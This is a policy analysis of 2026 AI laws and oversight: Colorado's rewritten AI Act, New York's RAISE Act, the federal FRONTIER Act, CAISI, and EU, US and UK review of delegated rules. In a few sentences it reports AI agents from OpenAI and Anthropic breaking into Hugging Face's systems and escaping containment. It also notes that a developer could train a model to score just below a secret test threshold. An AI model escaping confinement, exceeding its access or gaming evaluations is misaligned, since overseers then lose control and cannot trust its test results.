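Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, was the first comprehensive state law on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems, which made or were a substantial factor in "consequential decisions" about employment, lending, housing, health care and similar matters. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), companies had to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, in which a system treats people unfairly because of characteristics such as race or sex. They also had to assess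 each system's impact, run a risk-management programme and report known or foreseeable discrimination to the Attorney General.

Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 but complained of its "complex compliance regime" and called for changes. Legislators tried to amend it in their regular 2025 session and failed. Polis then called a special session, partly to try again, but none of several competing bills passed, and legislators only postponed the law until 30 June 2026. In October 2025 Polis set up a working group, which released a draft in mid-March 2026. The Legislature adopted it "nearly verbatim", according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon, and Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

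Colorado Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the 2024 version "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The table compares the two laws.

| Outcome | Provision | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Notice to people | Before a company uses a system on them and after a decision against them | Both, with more freedom over the form of the first |
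| Kept | Challenge to a decision | Right to appeal | Right to review by a trained person who can overrule the system, where "commercially reasonable" |
| Narrowed | Systems covered | Those that are a "substantial factor" in a decision | Those that "materially influence" one, with a long list of exclusions |
| Narrowed | Liability | Developer and user each liable for the whole harm | Each liable for its share of the fault |
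| Narrowed | Start date | 30 June 2026, after one delay | 1 January 2027 |
| Handed to an agency | Content of notices after a decision against someone | Attorney General could make rules | Attorney General must make rules |
| Deleted | Duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | None |
| Deleted | Impact assessments and risk-management programmes | Yes | None |
| Deleted | Reports of discrimination to the Attorney General | Yes | None |
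| Added | Time to correct violations | None | 60 days, until 2030 |
| Added | Ban on contracts that shift liability for a party's own discrimination | None | Yes |

Supporters of the change can argue that assessments often become paperwork, and that a clear duty to notify people is easier for companies to follow than a general duty of care. Discrimination also remains illegal under other state laws. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements and exempts many of the industries likely to use these systems.

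The deletions also removed one of the Attorney General's best sources of evidence for the additional rules that legislators gave the office to write. A rejection notice explains how a system contributed to one decision, but discrimination usually shows up only when someone compares many decisions, for example the shares of women and men that a hiring tool rejects. An impact assessment could have included that comparison, and the duty to report discrimination would have brought some of the results to the Attorney General. The office must now rely on complaints, its own investigations and records that companies keep for three years.

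### What "materially influence" leaves open

The new law defines "materially influence" only in outline. A system materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people. Spell-checkers, firewalls and software that only summarises information for a person to review do not count.

Suppose an employer's software scores 200 job applications. If a recruiter reads only the top 20, the software has plainly influenced the rejection of the other 180. If the recruiter reads all 200 and looks at the scores afterwards, the software's influence is harder to determine. The recruiter's choices might match the scores in 95% of cases because the scores were persuasive, or because both relied on the same evidence. The employer could find out by having recruiters judge some applications without seeing the scores. The Attorney General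 cannot run that experiment, and the new law does not require the employer to.

A legislature has reason to delegate this question because the answer depends on how people use software and will vary between industries, and because an agency can revise examples more easily than legislators can revise a definition. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon, legislators suggested that the rules include "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators". The list of exclusions limits the Attorney General in one direction, much like the ceiling in the simple model, because no rule can bring spell-checkers into the law.

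Lawyers disagree about whether Colorado's Attorney General must define "materially influence". Shook, Hardy & Bacon and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) say that the Attorney General must write rules only on notices after an adverse decision. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) says that the rules must also give guidance on "materially influence". If the first reading is right, the Attorney General could leave the law's scope to the courts.

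### The xAI lawsuit

In April 2026 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to stop Colorado from enforcing the 2024 law. It argued that the law violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on its side. Colorado's Attorney General then agreed to pause enforcement, and he and xAI jointly asked the court to approve the pause. The judge barred him from enforcing the law, or even opening an investigation under it, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement that legislators passed in the same session, so it applies to SB 26-189.

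xAI's lawsuit cannot explain most of the new law's wording, because the working group had published its draft a month before the suit and legislators barely altered it. Legislators did delete the duties on algorithmic discrimination that xAI had attacked, as one would expect if the suit had influenced them. The suit may also have helped the bill pass quickly and by a large majority after two failures, because legislators could see that the old law might never take effect. Federal pressure began earlier, with President Trump's executive order of December 2025 against state AI laws, which named Colorado's three months before the draft appeared.

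### Information, bargaining and lawsuits

Neither legislature had seen its law in operation. Colorado's 2024 duties never took effect, and no developer had reported an incident under New York's June text. The agencies therefore could not have had their usual advantage of knowing how the law was working. Legislators had the drafts, the objections and, in New York's case, another state's statute.

Bargaining with the governor best explains New York's amendment. The changes came at signing, after a reported veto threat, and moved authority from an elected Attorney General to the governor's own department. Each side also got something in the final text. The sponsors list the shorter deadline, the office and its fees as protections that go beyond California's law, while Hochul got California's framework and smaller fines. The sponsors also say technology companies and investors spent millions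 opposing the bill, which may have influenced her terms.

In Colorado, industry's objections and the governor's view agreed for two years, so it is difficult to separate them. Polis had publicly supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Taft traces SB 26-189 to negotiations between groups that wanted more consumer protection and groups worried about costs. Better information may have improved individual definitions, and it is a plausible reason for leaving an agency to define "materially influence". But it is a weak explanation for the deletions, nearly all of which reduced companies' duties. No independent body appears to have checked what the assessments would have cost or found.

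Colorado's Attorney General writes the rules and alone enforces them, so the office can use what it learns from cases when it revises a rule. He also joined forty state attorneys general in opposing the ban that Polis supported, so he probably favours stricter regulation than the governor does. In New York, DFS makes the rules and receives the reports, while the Attorney General sues. On 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will enforce the RAISE Act and also develop policy proposals, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York's legislators could therefore hear from two expert bodies that answer to different people. How useful this is will depend on whether DFS shares its incident reports with the Attorney General, which the law tells DFS to consider but does not require.

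New York's office, now called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened its registration portal on 10 November. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. EconoTimes reported on registration and incident reporting but mentioned no proposed regulations under the office's wider power to add duties.

Colorado's compulsory rules are due on the same day, which is also when SB 26-189 starts to apply. If the Attorney General uses all the time allowed, companies will get the notice rules on the day they must start following them. xAI had until 11 June to renew its request for an injunction against the new law. If it did, the Attorney General can adopt the rules but cannot enforce the law until two weeks after the judge decides.

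## The US Congress and the federal AI testing centre

Congress has no law on frontier models, so its members spent 2026 revising drafts of one, while New York and Colorado rewrote laws they had already passed. Meanwhile, the executive branch tested models under voluntary agreements and drew up a framework for reviewing new ones. The White House kept the framework secret.

### A testing centre without a statute

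The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. CAISI tests models that companies choose to share and has no regulatory role. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology vendor, reports that CAISI has voluntary agreements with five frontier developers. Government testers with early access can learn, for example, whether an unreleased model would help an attacker break into software.

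The Department of Commerce largely decides how much Congress hears from CAISI. CAISI has no founding statute to set out what it must report or to stop a future administration from closing it without asking Congress.

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress provided at most $10 million for 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment proposing $100 million, but withdrew it because it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, again because nobody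 on the committee knew the right number.

CAISI's managers would know their workload better than the committee, but federal officials normally have to defend the president's budget request rather than give their own figure. The committee therefore had to set CAISI's budget without an estimate from the agency itself.

A committee's majority can also limit what Congress asks an agency to find out. At the same meeting Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said she had wanted to offer an amendment for NIST to study how data centres' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She said she did not offer it because the majority had threatened to withdraw the whole bill if she did. The chairman, Brian Babin, replied that he encouraged debate but that members should not assume the committee would consider every amendment.

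### The June order and the export controls

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. In May the White House had withdrawn an earlier draft that would have given the government 90 days to review a model before release. The signed version asks developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". It also states that it creates no licensing requirement. A commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, warned that developers might find it hard to refuse because refusing could attract national security scrutiny.

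The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, rather than CAISI, decide which models the order covers. They had 60 days to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. That threshold may be secret, whereas the bills in Congress use a public compute threshold.

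Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare, a legal publication, argued in October that the government now had a licensing system in practice. No law required the administration to explain its decision to House members, so they had to write to ask why it had acted.

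The Congressional Research Service could explain only what was public. Its *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarised the order for members on 9 July, three weeks before officials finished the framework for implementing it.

### A framework that companies saw and Congress could not read

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House showed companies the finished text at a meeting on 4 August but did not let them scan or photograph it (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). It had no plans to publish the text (Forlini, Fortune, 2026). Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered or which partners would get early access.

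Companies had sent the White House redlines of the draft, much as agencies send redlines to congressional staff. The companies still had questions. One of Axios' sources said the definition of a covered model amounted to telling developers they would know when they were making one. The framework also had no process for reporting incidents to the public.

On the day of the meeting, Senate Democrats called the administration's approach to AI "unpredictable" (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). A White House official later told Axios only that work with industry on the framework was continuing.

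Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argued on the group's behalf that officials were choosing, without oversight from Congress, which companies could release products. Josh Becker, a California state senator, gave the court a declaration supporting the group's request for a quick order, so at least one legislator was seeking the text through a private lawsuit.

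The government released 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October it refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them from the government's own index:

- The framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July, which the government withheld partly on national security grounds.
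- A draft of the executive order that discusses legal authority, which it withheld as confidential advice.
- 28 messages, nearly all emails to AI labs, identifying trusted partners, which it withheld partly because the names came from companies' confidential customer lists.

Some of this secrecy has an obvious purpose. A hostile government would want to know which companies hold an unreleased hacking model, and a developer that knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold. The case for hiding the legal basis is weaker, because the government did not claim that releasing that record would endanger national security, and legislators would want to know the framework's legal authority when deciding whether to replace it with a statute.

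FOIA's exemptions limit what the public can obtain, but the act does not authorise agencies to withhold records from Congress. A member acting alone still cannot compel an agency to answer. Committee majorities can issue subpoenas, and in 2026 the president's party held the majority in both chambers.

### From a 269-page draft to a 74-page bill

Two days after the president signed the order, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Its 269 pages covered frontier models, jobs, cybersecurity and research, and included text from a dozen other bipartisan bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its frontier model sections borrowed heavily from California and New York, and its outside audits resembled those in Illinois's law. Congress was taking technical wording from state legislatures,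 as New York had from California.

Advocates of AI safeguards and the technology industry both objected to parts of the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reported that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours AI safeguards, called the draft's three-year override of state laws a "generational mistake". NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, supported the effort but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime". The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

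Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate 74-page bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The table compares it with the June draft.

| Outcome | Provision | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Harm that counts as catastrophic | More than 50 people killed or injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same, with "serious" injury |
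| Kept | Largest ordinary fine | $1 million a day | Same |
| Narrowed | Developers that must hire a licensed verifier | Over $500 million in revenue in a year | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Narrowed | Override of state law | Laws that specifically regulate AI development, for three years | Laws on developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date |
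| Deleted | Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | None |
| Deleted | CAISI's role | Licenses verifiers and receives incident reports, with $100 million a year authorised | None |
| Deleted | End date for transparency and audit duties | After three years | None |
| Added | Emergency orders | Verifiers refer imminent dangers to the Attorney General | Verifiers refer them to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend a model |

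Some changes demanded more of developers. The deadline for reporting an incident fell from 15 days to 72 hours, the same as New York's.

The July bill's definition of a "large" developer includes some companies that the June draft left out and excludes others that it covered. The June draft used annual revenue alone, while the July bill requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory that earned $60 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI over that period would be large under the July bill but not the June draft. A software company earning $600 million a year and spending $100 million a year on AI would be large under the June draft but not the July bill. Both examples assume the company has trained a model above the compute threshold.

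The simple model predicts that when legislators learn something, a technical definition will tighten for some companies and loosen for others. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor, said that researchers, experts and civil society groups had improved the bill. None of the sponsors' statements credits CAISI or any other agency, but agencies usually give drafting help in confidence.

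Bargaining explains the other changes better. Limiting licensed verification to the largest companies addressed part of NetChoice's complaint, though other large developers would still need a yearly audit by an independent firm. Narrowing the override addressed some of the criticism from safety groups. The whistleblower section and CAISI are each covered by a separate bill, so dropping them shortened this bill without ending the effort to pass those measures.

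### Who would know what under the FRONTIER Act

The Secretary of Commerce would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write most of the rules. The president normally appoints under secretaries with the Senate's consent, so senators would lose the chance to question a candidate about AI at a confirmation hearing.

The Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of regulations within 180 days of enactment, after public notice and comment. They would cover the minimum content of developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and when a change to a model or framework is significant enough to trigger further duties. The revision of one air pollution standard took three years, so this is a tight schedule for an office that does not exist yet. The bill authorises no money for the work, apart from fees that cover the cost of registering developers. The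 Under Secretary would probably have to rely on the companies and, if the Secretary made its staff available, on CAISI.

Private verifiers would make most of the technical judgements. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and could get one only if the Under Secretary found every element of the proposal adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. The bill gives these panels no role in advising Congress or in setting the thresholds that decide which developers it covers.

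A verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $10 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. A verifier has little evidence to distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, so its assumptions could determine the result. Congress would also be leaving private organisations to decide how to weigh lives against commercial benefits, which is a political question.

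The information would then spread unevenly:

| Information | Under Secretary | State attorneys general who opt in | Congress | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual incident reports | Yes | Yes | Anonymised yearly summary, from January 2028 | No |
| Developers' summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | Yes | No duty to send them | No |
| Verifiers' assessments | Full | At least a redacted copy | No separate copy | Redacted copy |
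| Emergency orders | Consulted by the Secretary | No special right | Within three days, with the reasons | Final orders, with redactions |
| Market for verifiers | Licensing records | No special right | Yearly report from GAO | No duty to publish |

A state attorney general who opted in would therefore see individual incidents that members of Congress would learn about only as part of a total. The bill limits the yearly summary much as California and New York limit theirs.

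Under the bill, GAO's report would be Congress's only regular source of information that does not depend on the Commerce Department. It would cover how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the AI industry. GAO would not have to assess whether the verifiers' methods work.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could act without the Under Secretary's agreement.

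Four congressional committees would receive each order and the reasons for it within three days, and a report on the use of the power twice a year. They would also receive any technical assessment, but the Secretary would have to prepare one only after publishing methods for assessing such risks, so an administration that published no methods would not have to provide one. The committees would not automatically see the Under Secretary's advice, so they might not learn that the government's expert had disagreed. The House Science Committee, which approved the CAISI bill, is not among the four.

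Congress would still learn far more under these provisions than it did in June. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order issued any other way. But the limit depends on the reason officials give, so it might not stop export controls imposed for another reason, such as foreign access to a model.

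### A threshold that can only rise

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise this threshold by regulation, along with the revenue and spending thresholds, but could not lower any of them. At least every two years, the office would have to review the thresholds, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish its reasons.

The bill lists advances in algorithmic efficiency among the things the Under Secretary must consider. These advances let developers build equally capable models with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If a developer could match a dangerous model using 4 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary might be the first official to know but would have no power to cover the new model. Congress would have to pass another law, and nothing would require the Under Secretary to recommend one.

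For an agency that prefers strict rules, the simple model also led to a one-way limit, but a much looser one than Congress would set here. Suppose again that R = 1, b = 0.3 and the statute is Congress's best guess, p = 0. An agency that can only loosen the rule can correct a law that turns out too strict but not one that turns out too lax, so Congress's expected loss is 0.203. The loss would be 0.072 under the best ceiling and 0.333 if nobody could adjust the rule. If the agency is lenient instead, with b = −0.3, and can still only loosen the rule, the loss is 0.221.

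A one-way limit also has a defence that is missing from the model. Extending legal duties to smaller companies is arguably a decision for elected legislators, as California's trade groups said about SB 53. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, praised the bill for sparing startups unnecessary red tape. Congress could keep that protection and still be better informed by requiring the Under Secretary to report when a threshold should fall.

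The text that Trahan's office posted also contains a drafting error. The clause on thresholds refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 has numbered paragraphs and no subsection (l). The intended definition is paragraph 12, and l is the twelfth letter, so the drafters probably renumbered the section without updating the references. Agency lawyers or a congressional technology office could catch such mistakes in an afternoon.

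### A break-in supplies the missing case

The break-in at Hugging Face became public in the week the sponsors introduced the bill. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, cited it in her statement on 23 July as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The posted text is dated 22 July, so the drafters had probably written most of it before they knew of the break-in.

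The bill's definition of an incident is nevertheless broader than the states'. It includes "loss of control" of a model and does not require that anyone die or be injured. The bill does not define "loss of control", but OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' break-in within 72 hours. Members of the public could also file reports, so the company whose systems the agents entered could have reported the break-in itself.

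The bill contained no specific duty to keep a model confined during testing. In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was seeking to add language on containment, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. He also wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. He had learned of the gap from an accident at a company, not from a published CAISI finding, and could see why it mattered without a technical adviser.

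Public events have an advantage over agency advice because everyone can examine the same case and no official chooses which members of Congress hear about it. But they draw attention to risks that have already caused visible trouble. Anthropic found that AI was speeding up its research without any public incident, such as a break-in, to report. If Congress revised a bill only after accidents, it would neglect that kind of risk.

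When the founders of the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus announced it in November, they cited the escapes of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, reports that co-chair George Whitesides, a California Democrat, said most other House groups either educated members or wrote bills within one party. The caucus plans to help bills reach the House floor.

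### Overriding the states

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how companies use AI and set rules for their own purchases. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the restriction is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

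The word "new" leaves this in doubt, because a state could argue that obligations already in force when Congress passed the bill are not new. The bill does not let the Under Secretary decide the question, so after *Loper Bright* a federal court would have to settle it, and the sponsors' summary would not bind that court.

If the sponsors are right, the override would create a gap in the information governments receive. The clause has no separate start date, so it would take effect as soon as the bill became law. Developers would have up to a year to publish the federal safety frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. In the meantime, California and New York could not enforce their own requirements on those subjects.

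The override would also cut short the main test of how such duties work. California's reporting duty took effect in January 2026, and New York's, with a shorter deadline, will follow in January 2027. Without the override, Congress could compare the results of the two laws before choosing between them. The case for the override is that risks from frontier models cross state borders, and a developer should not have to report the same incident to several governments on different forms. The bill partly meets both concerns by letting state attorneys general receive the federal reports and sue developers.

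### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates said it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, apparently the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws.

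The rule on blocking models would make a large difference. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can block a model first, and the developer can challenge a final order in court later. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove its case while the model stayed in use, and the developer would hold much of the evidence.

Anthropic could fairly answer that courts protect companies against hasty or political decisions. The government had forced it to withdraw two models in June, apparently after a warning from Amazon whose seriousness Anthropic disputed. But the company would benefit from the change, so in the simple model its advice deserves less weight than if it had proposed a stricter rule for itself.

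Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, but did not address the complaints about licences and courts.

A company's draft can contain useful knowledge because the company's staff know how they test models and which duties they could meet. Congressional staff can use that knowledge safely only if they know what the company left out. Those who received the draft in confidence knew who had written it but had no public criticism to compare it with. The leak led to public criticism before any member had introduced the text, which seldom happens with an agency's confidential edits.

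### Where the bills stand

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action, so Subramanyam's containment language had not become part of the bill.

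Members lacked agreement as well as information. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation. These bills, like the technology office bill, will lapse if they have not become law by early January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that Democratic gains in the November elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

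## Powers to block, revisit or be told about technical AI rules

The FRONTIER Act would leave many technical decisions to one official, and the EU's AI Act already leaves many to the Commission. Legislatures that delegate in this way usually keep some means of oversight, such as the power to block rules, demand reports or summon the officials in charge, or a fixed date for reconsidering the law. Each tool works only if legislators notice a problem in time and understand it.

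### Who would notice a bad rule

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways legislators can monitor an agency. They can routinely examine samples of its decisions, as police officers patrol a neighbourhood. They can also create procedures that let citizens and interest groups see what the agency is doing, and wait for someone to raise the alarm. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer to wait for complaints. Inspectors spend most of their time on decisions that nobody minds, while a complaint comes from a voter or group who cares about the problem and has already done some of the research.

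Legislators would probably hear more complaints when an agency tightens a technical AI rule than when it loosens one. If an agency lowers a compute threshold so that five more developers must report incidents, all five will notice at once, and their lawyers can write to a committee the same week. If it raises the threshold so that five developers are exempt, those companies have no reason to object, and people whom their models might harm will not know they have lost protection. Larger developers might complain that their rivals are exempt, and nonprofits that follow AI policy might object on principle. Employees of the exempt companies would know the most, but California protects few of them when they speak out, and the FRONTIER Act contains no whistleblower protection.

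Legislators would also have to understand the complaint. An argument about how an agency counts training computation is much harder to follow than an argument that a 72-hour deadline is too short. For example, a developer may train a small model on the output of a large one, and experts can disagree about whether the computation used to produce that output should count. A legislator who hears both the developer's and the agency's answers has little basis for choosing between them.

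A dispute about food labels suggests that legislators can challenge a technical rule without studying the subject themselves if a public body with relevant expertise has published different advice and its reasons. The European Commission wanted food ingredients to carry a "[nano]" label only if at least 50% of their particles were small enough to count as nanoparticles. The European Food Safety Authority, the EU's expert agency on food, had recommended considering a lower figure for food, such as 10%, because of uncertainty about safety. In April 2024 the European Parliament objected to the Commission's rule on the ground that the 50% threshold "is not based on sound scientific arguments", according to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's business.

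### The veto over EU delegated acts

The Parliament could object because the Commission had made the rule through a delegated act. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may let the Commission supplement or amend its non-essential parts through such acts. The Commission sends each act to Parliament and the Council at the same time, and the act cannot take effect if either objects before a deadline. A law can also let either institution take the power back. The objecting institution must state its reasons, according to *Delegated acts and implementing measures*, a chapter of another EU law. It cannot rewrite the act, so it can only choose between the Commission's text and the existing rule.

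The procedure starts when legislators receive the full text of a delegated act, but they may have little time to read it. The European Parliament's *Delegated acts (Rule 111(2))* (2023), part of the minutes of a plenary sitting, lists an act on test procedures for car systems that warn distracted drivers. Parliament received it on 13 July 2023 and had two months to object. The minutes are dated 13 September, the day that period ended. The committee responsible may have seen the act earlier, but much of the period fell in the summer break. The AI Act allows three months, which Parliament or the Council can extend by another three.

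Blocking an act also takes many votes. For the Council to object, at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote to do so. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, so absences and abstentions have the same effect as votes against objecting. In February 2022 members objected to a rule on fisheries funding by 368 votes to 297, as Parltrack records. Parliament had 705 seats at the time, so the objection needed 353 votes and passed with 15 to spare.

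The European Parliament rarely objects to delegated acts. According to its *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, it received 166 in the term that ended in 2014, 646 in the next term and 901 from 2019 to 2024, or more than three a week. It objected to 16 across the three terms, about 1%. From 2019 to 2024 it also rejected 15 other proposed objections and gave the Commission early notice 36 times that it would not object.

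Kaeding (2017), in *Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking*, followed 545 delegated acts between December 2009 and April 2017. Members of Parliament proposed objections to 33 of them. Committees turned down 16 of these proposals, the full Parliament rejected 11 and six succeeded. The Council vetoed two acts. Kaeding had expected the Council to object more often than Parliament, because a few dozen governments can agree more easily than hundreds of members from many parties, but he found little difference.

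Kaeding explains the low numbers by weighing the effort of objecting against the reward. Delegated acts are technical, so a member must spend time understanding one and then persuade colleagues who have not read it. Members have few staff and little time before the deadline. Objections will therefore tend to come from members with a strong interest in the subject, often with the help of an interest group that has followed it for years. Three of the six successful objections came from the committee responsible for the environment and food safety, and one of those concerned an earlier definition of nanomaterials.

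A veto can also have effects without a vote. Kaeding and Stack (2016), in *A dearth of legislative vetoes*, argue that the Commission dislikes public conflict with Parliament and will often change a draft to avoid it. The right to object would then give individual members bargaining power in private conversations. This is plausible, but the voting record cannot confirm it, because there would be very few objections whether Parliament won every private negotiation or read none of the drafts. Kaeding and Stack also point out that private bargaining might mainly help interest groups that lobby legislators behind the scenes.

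In the simple model, a veto that is hard to use can be better for legislators than one that is easy to use. When the legislature can reject proposals freely, its loss is 0.162. If rejecting a proposal is so difficult that the legislature never does it, the agency does what it prefers and the loss falls to 0.09, the same as under full delegation. This holds only when the agency's aims are close to the legislature's. If the agency wanted an outcome of 0.7 instead of 0.3, the loss would be 0.49, which is worse than legislating with no information.

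Some of the most important technical rules for frontier models fall outside the veto. Developers can show that they meet their duties by following a code of practice. The Commission may approve a code and give it general validity through an implementing act, which national governments' representatives examine but Parliament cannot block, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Between 2019 and 2024, Parliament adopted 50 non-binding resolutions saying that implementing measures exceeded the Commission's powers. The veto doesn't cover the Commission's guidelines either, so neither Parliament nor the Council could formally object when the Commission's July 2025 guidelines used 10^23 operations as an indicative test of whether a model counts as general-purpose.

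### Disapproval by the US Congress

For almost fifty years, Congress reserved the right to cancel agency decisions without the president's agreement, though it rarely did so. The Supreme Court ended the practice in 1983, and the Congressional Review Act replaced it in 1996. Agencies must now send every final rule to both chambers and to GAO before it takes effect, and a major rule normally has to wait 60 days. Congress can then pass a resolution of disapproval, which the president must sign like any other bill. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so a simple majority is enough to pass it.

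Presidents seldom sign resolutions against their own administration's rules, and Congress has never overridden a veto of such a resolution. The act therefore matters mostly after the White House changes parties, when a new president and Congress can cancel rules from the last months of the previous administration. Congress disapproved one rule in the act's first twenty years, 16 in 2017 and 2018, three in 2021 and about 20 in 2025. Agencies issue several thousand rules a year, so even the 2025 total is under 1% of the rules issued in a normal year.

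Congress receives more information under the act than it uses. Members get each rule with a short explanation, and GAO reports on whether the agency followed the required steps for each major rule. GAO does not judge whether the agency's technical choices were right.

A disapproval also bars the agency from issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a law allowing it, and the scope of that bar can be hard to predict. If Congress rejected an increase in a compute threshold to 10^27 operations, the agency's lawyers would have to guess whether an increase to 5 × 10^26 was different enough. Congress cannot use the act against inaction, because an agency that leaves an obsolete threshold alone has made no rule to disapprove. Members also cannot vote against a text they cannot see, such as the White House's confidential testing framework.

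### British committees that read every rule

The UK Parliament comes closest to routine inspection. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee examines the powers each government bill would give to ministers. The department behind the bill must justify every power in a memorandum to the committee and explain why the bill does not settle the matter itself. If a British AI bill let a minister choose a compute threshold, the department would have to defend that choice in writing before the Lords debated the bill in detail. The committee reports early enough for members to change the wording, which is often the easiest time to limit an agency's discretion.

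A second Lords committee, the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, reads the regulations that ministers later make. It usually reports within about two weeks and draws the House's attention to any that are important, unclear or poorly explained, so other members do not have to read hundreds of documents a year. The committee can criticise a department for giving weak evidence, and departments sometimes respond with a better explanation.

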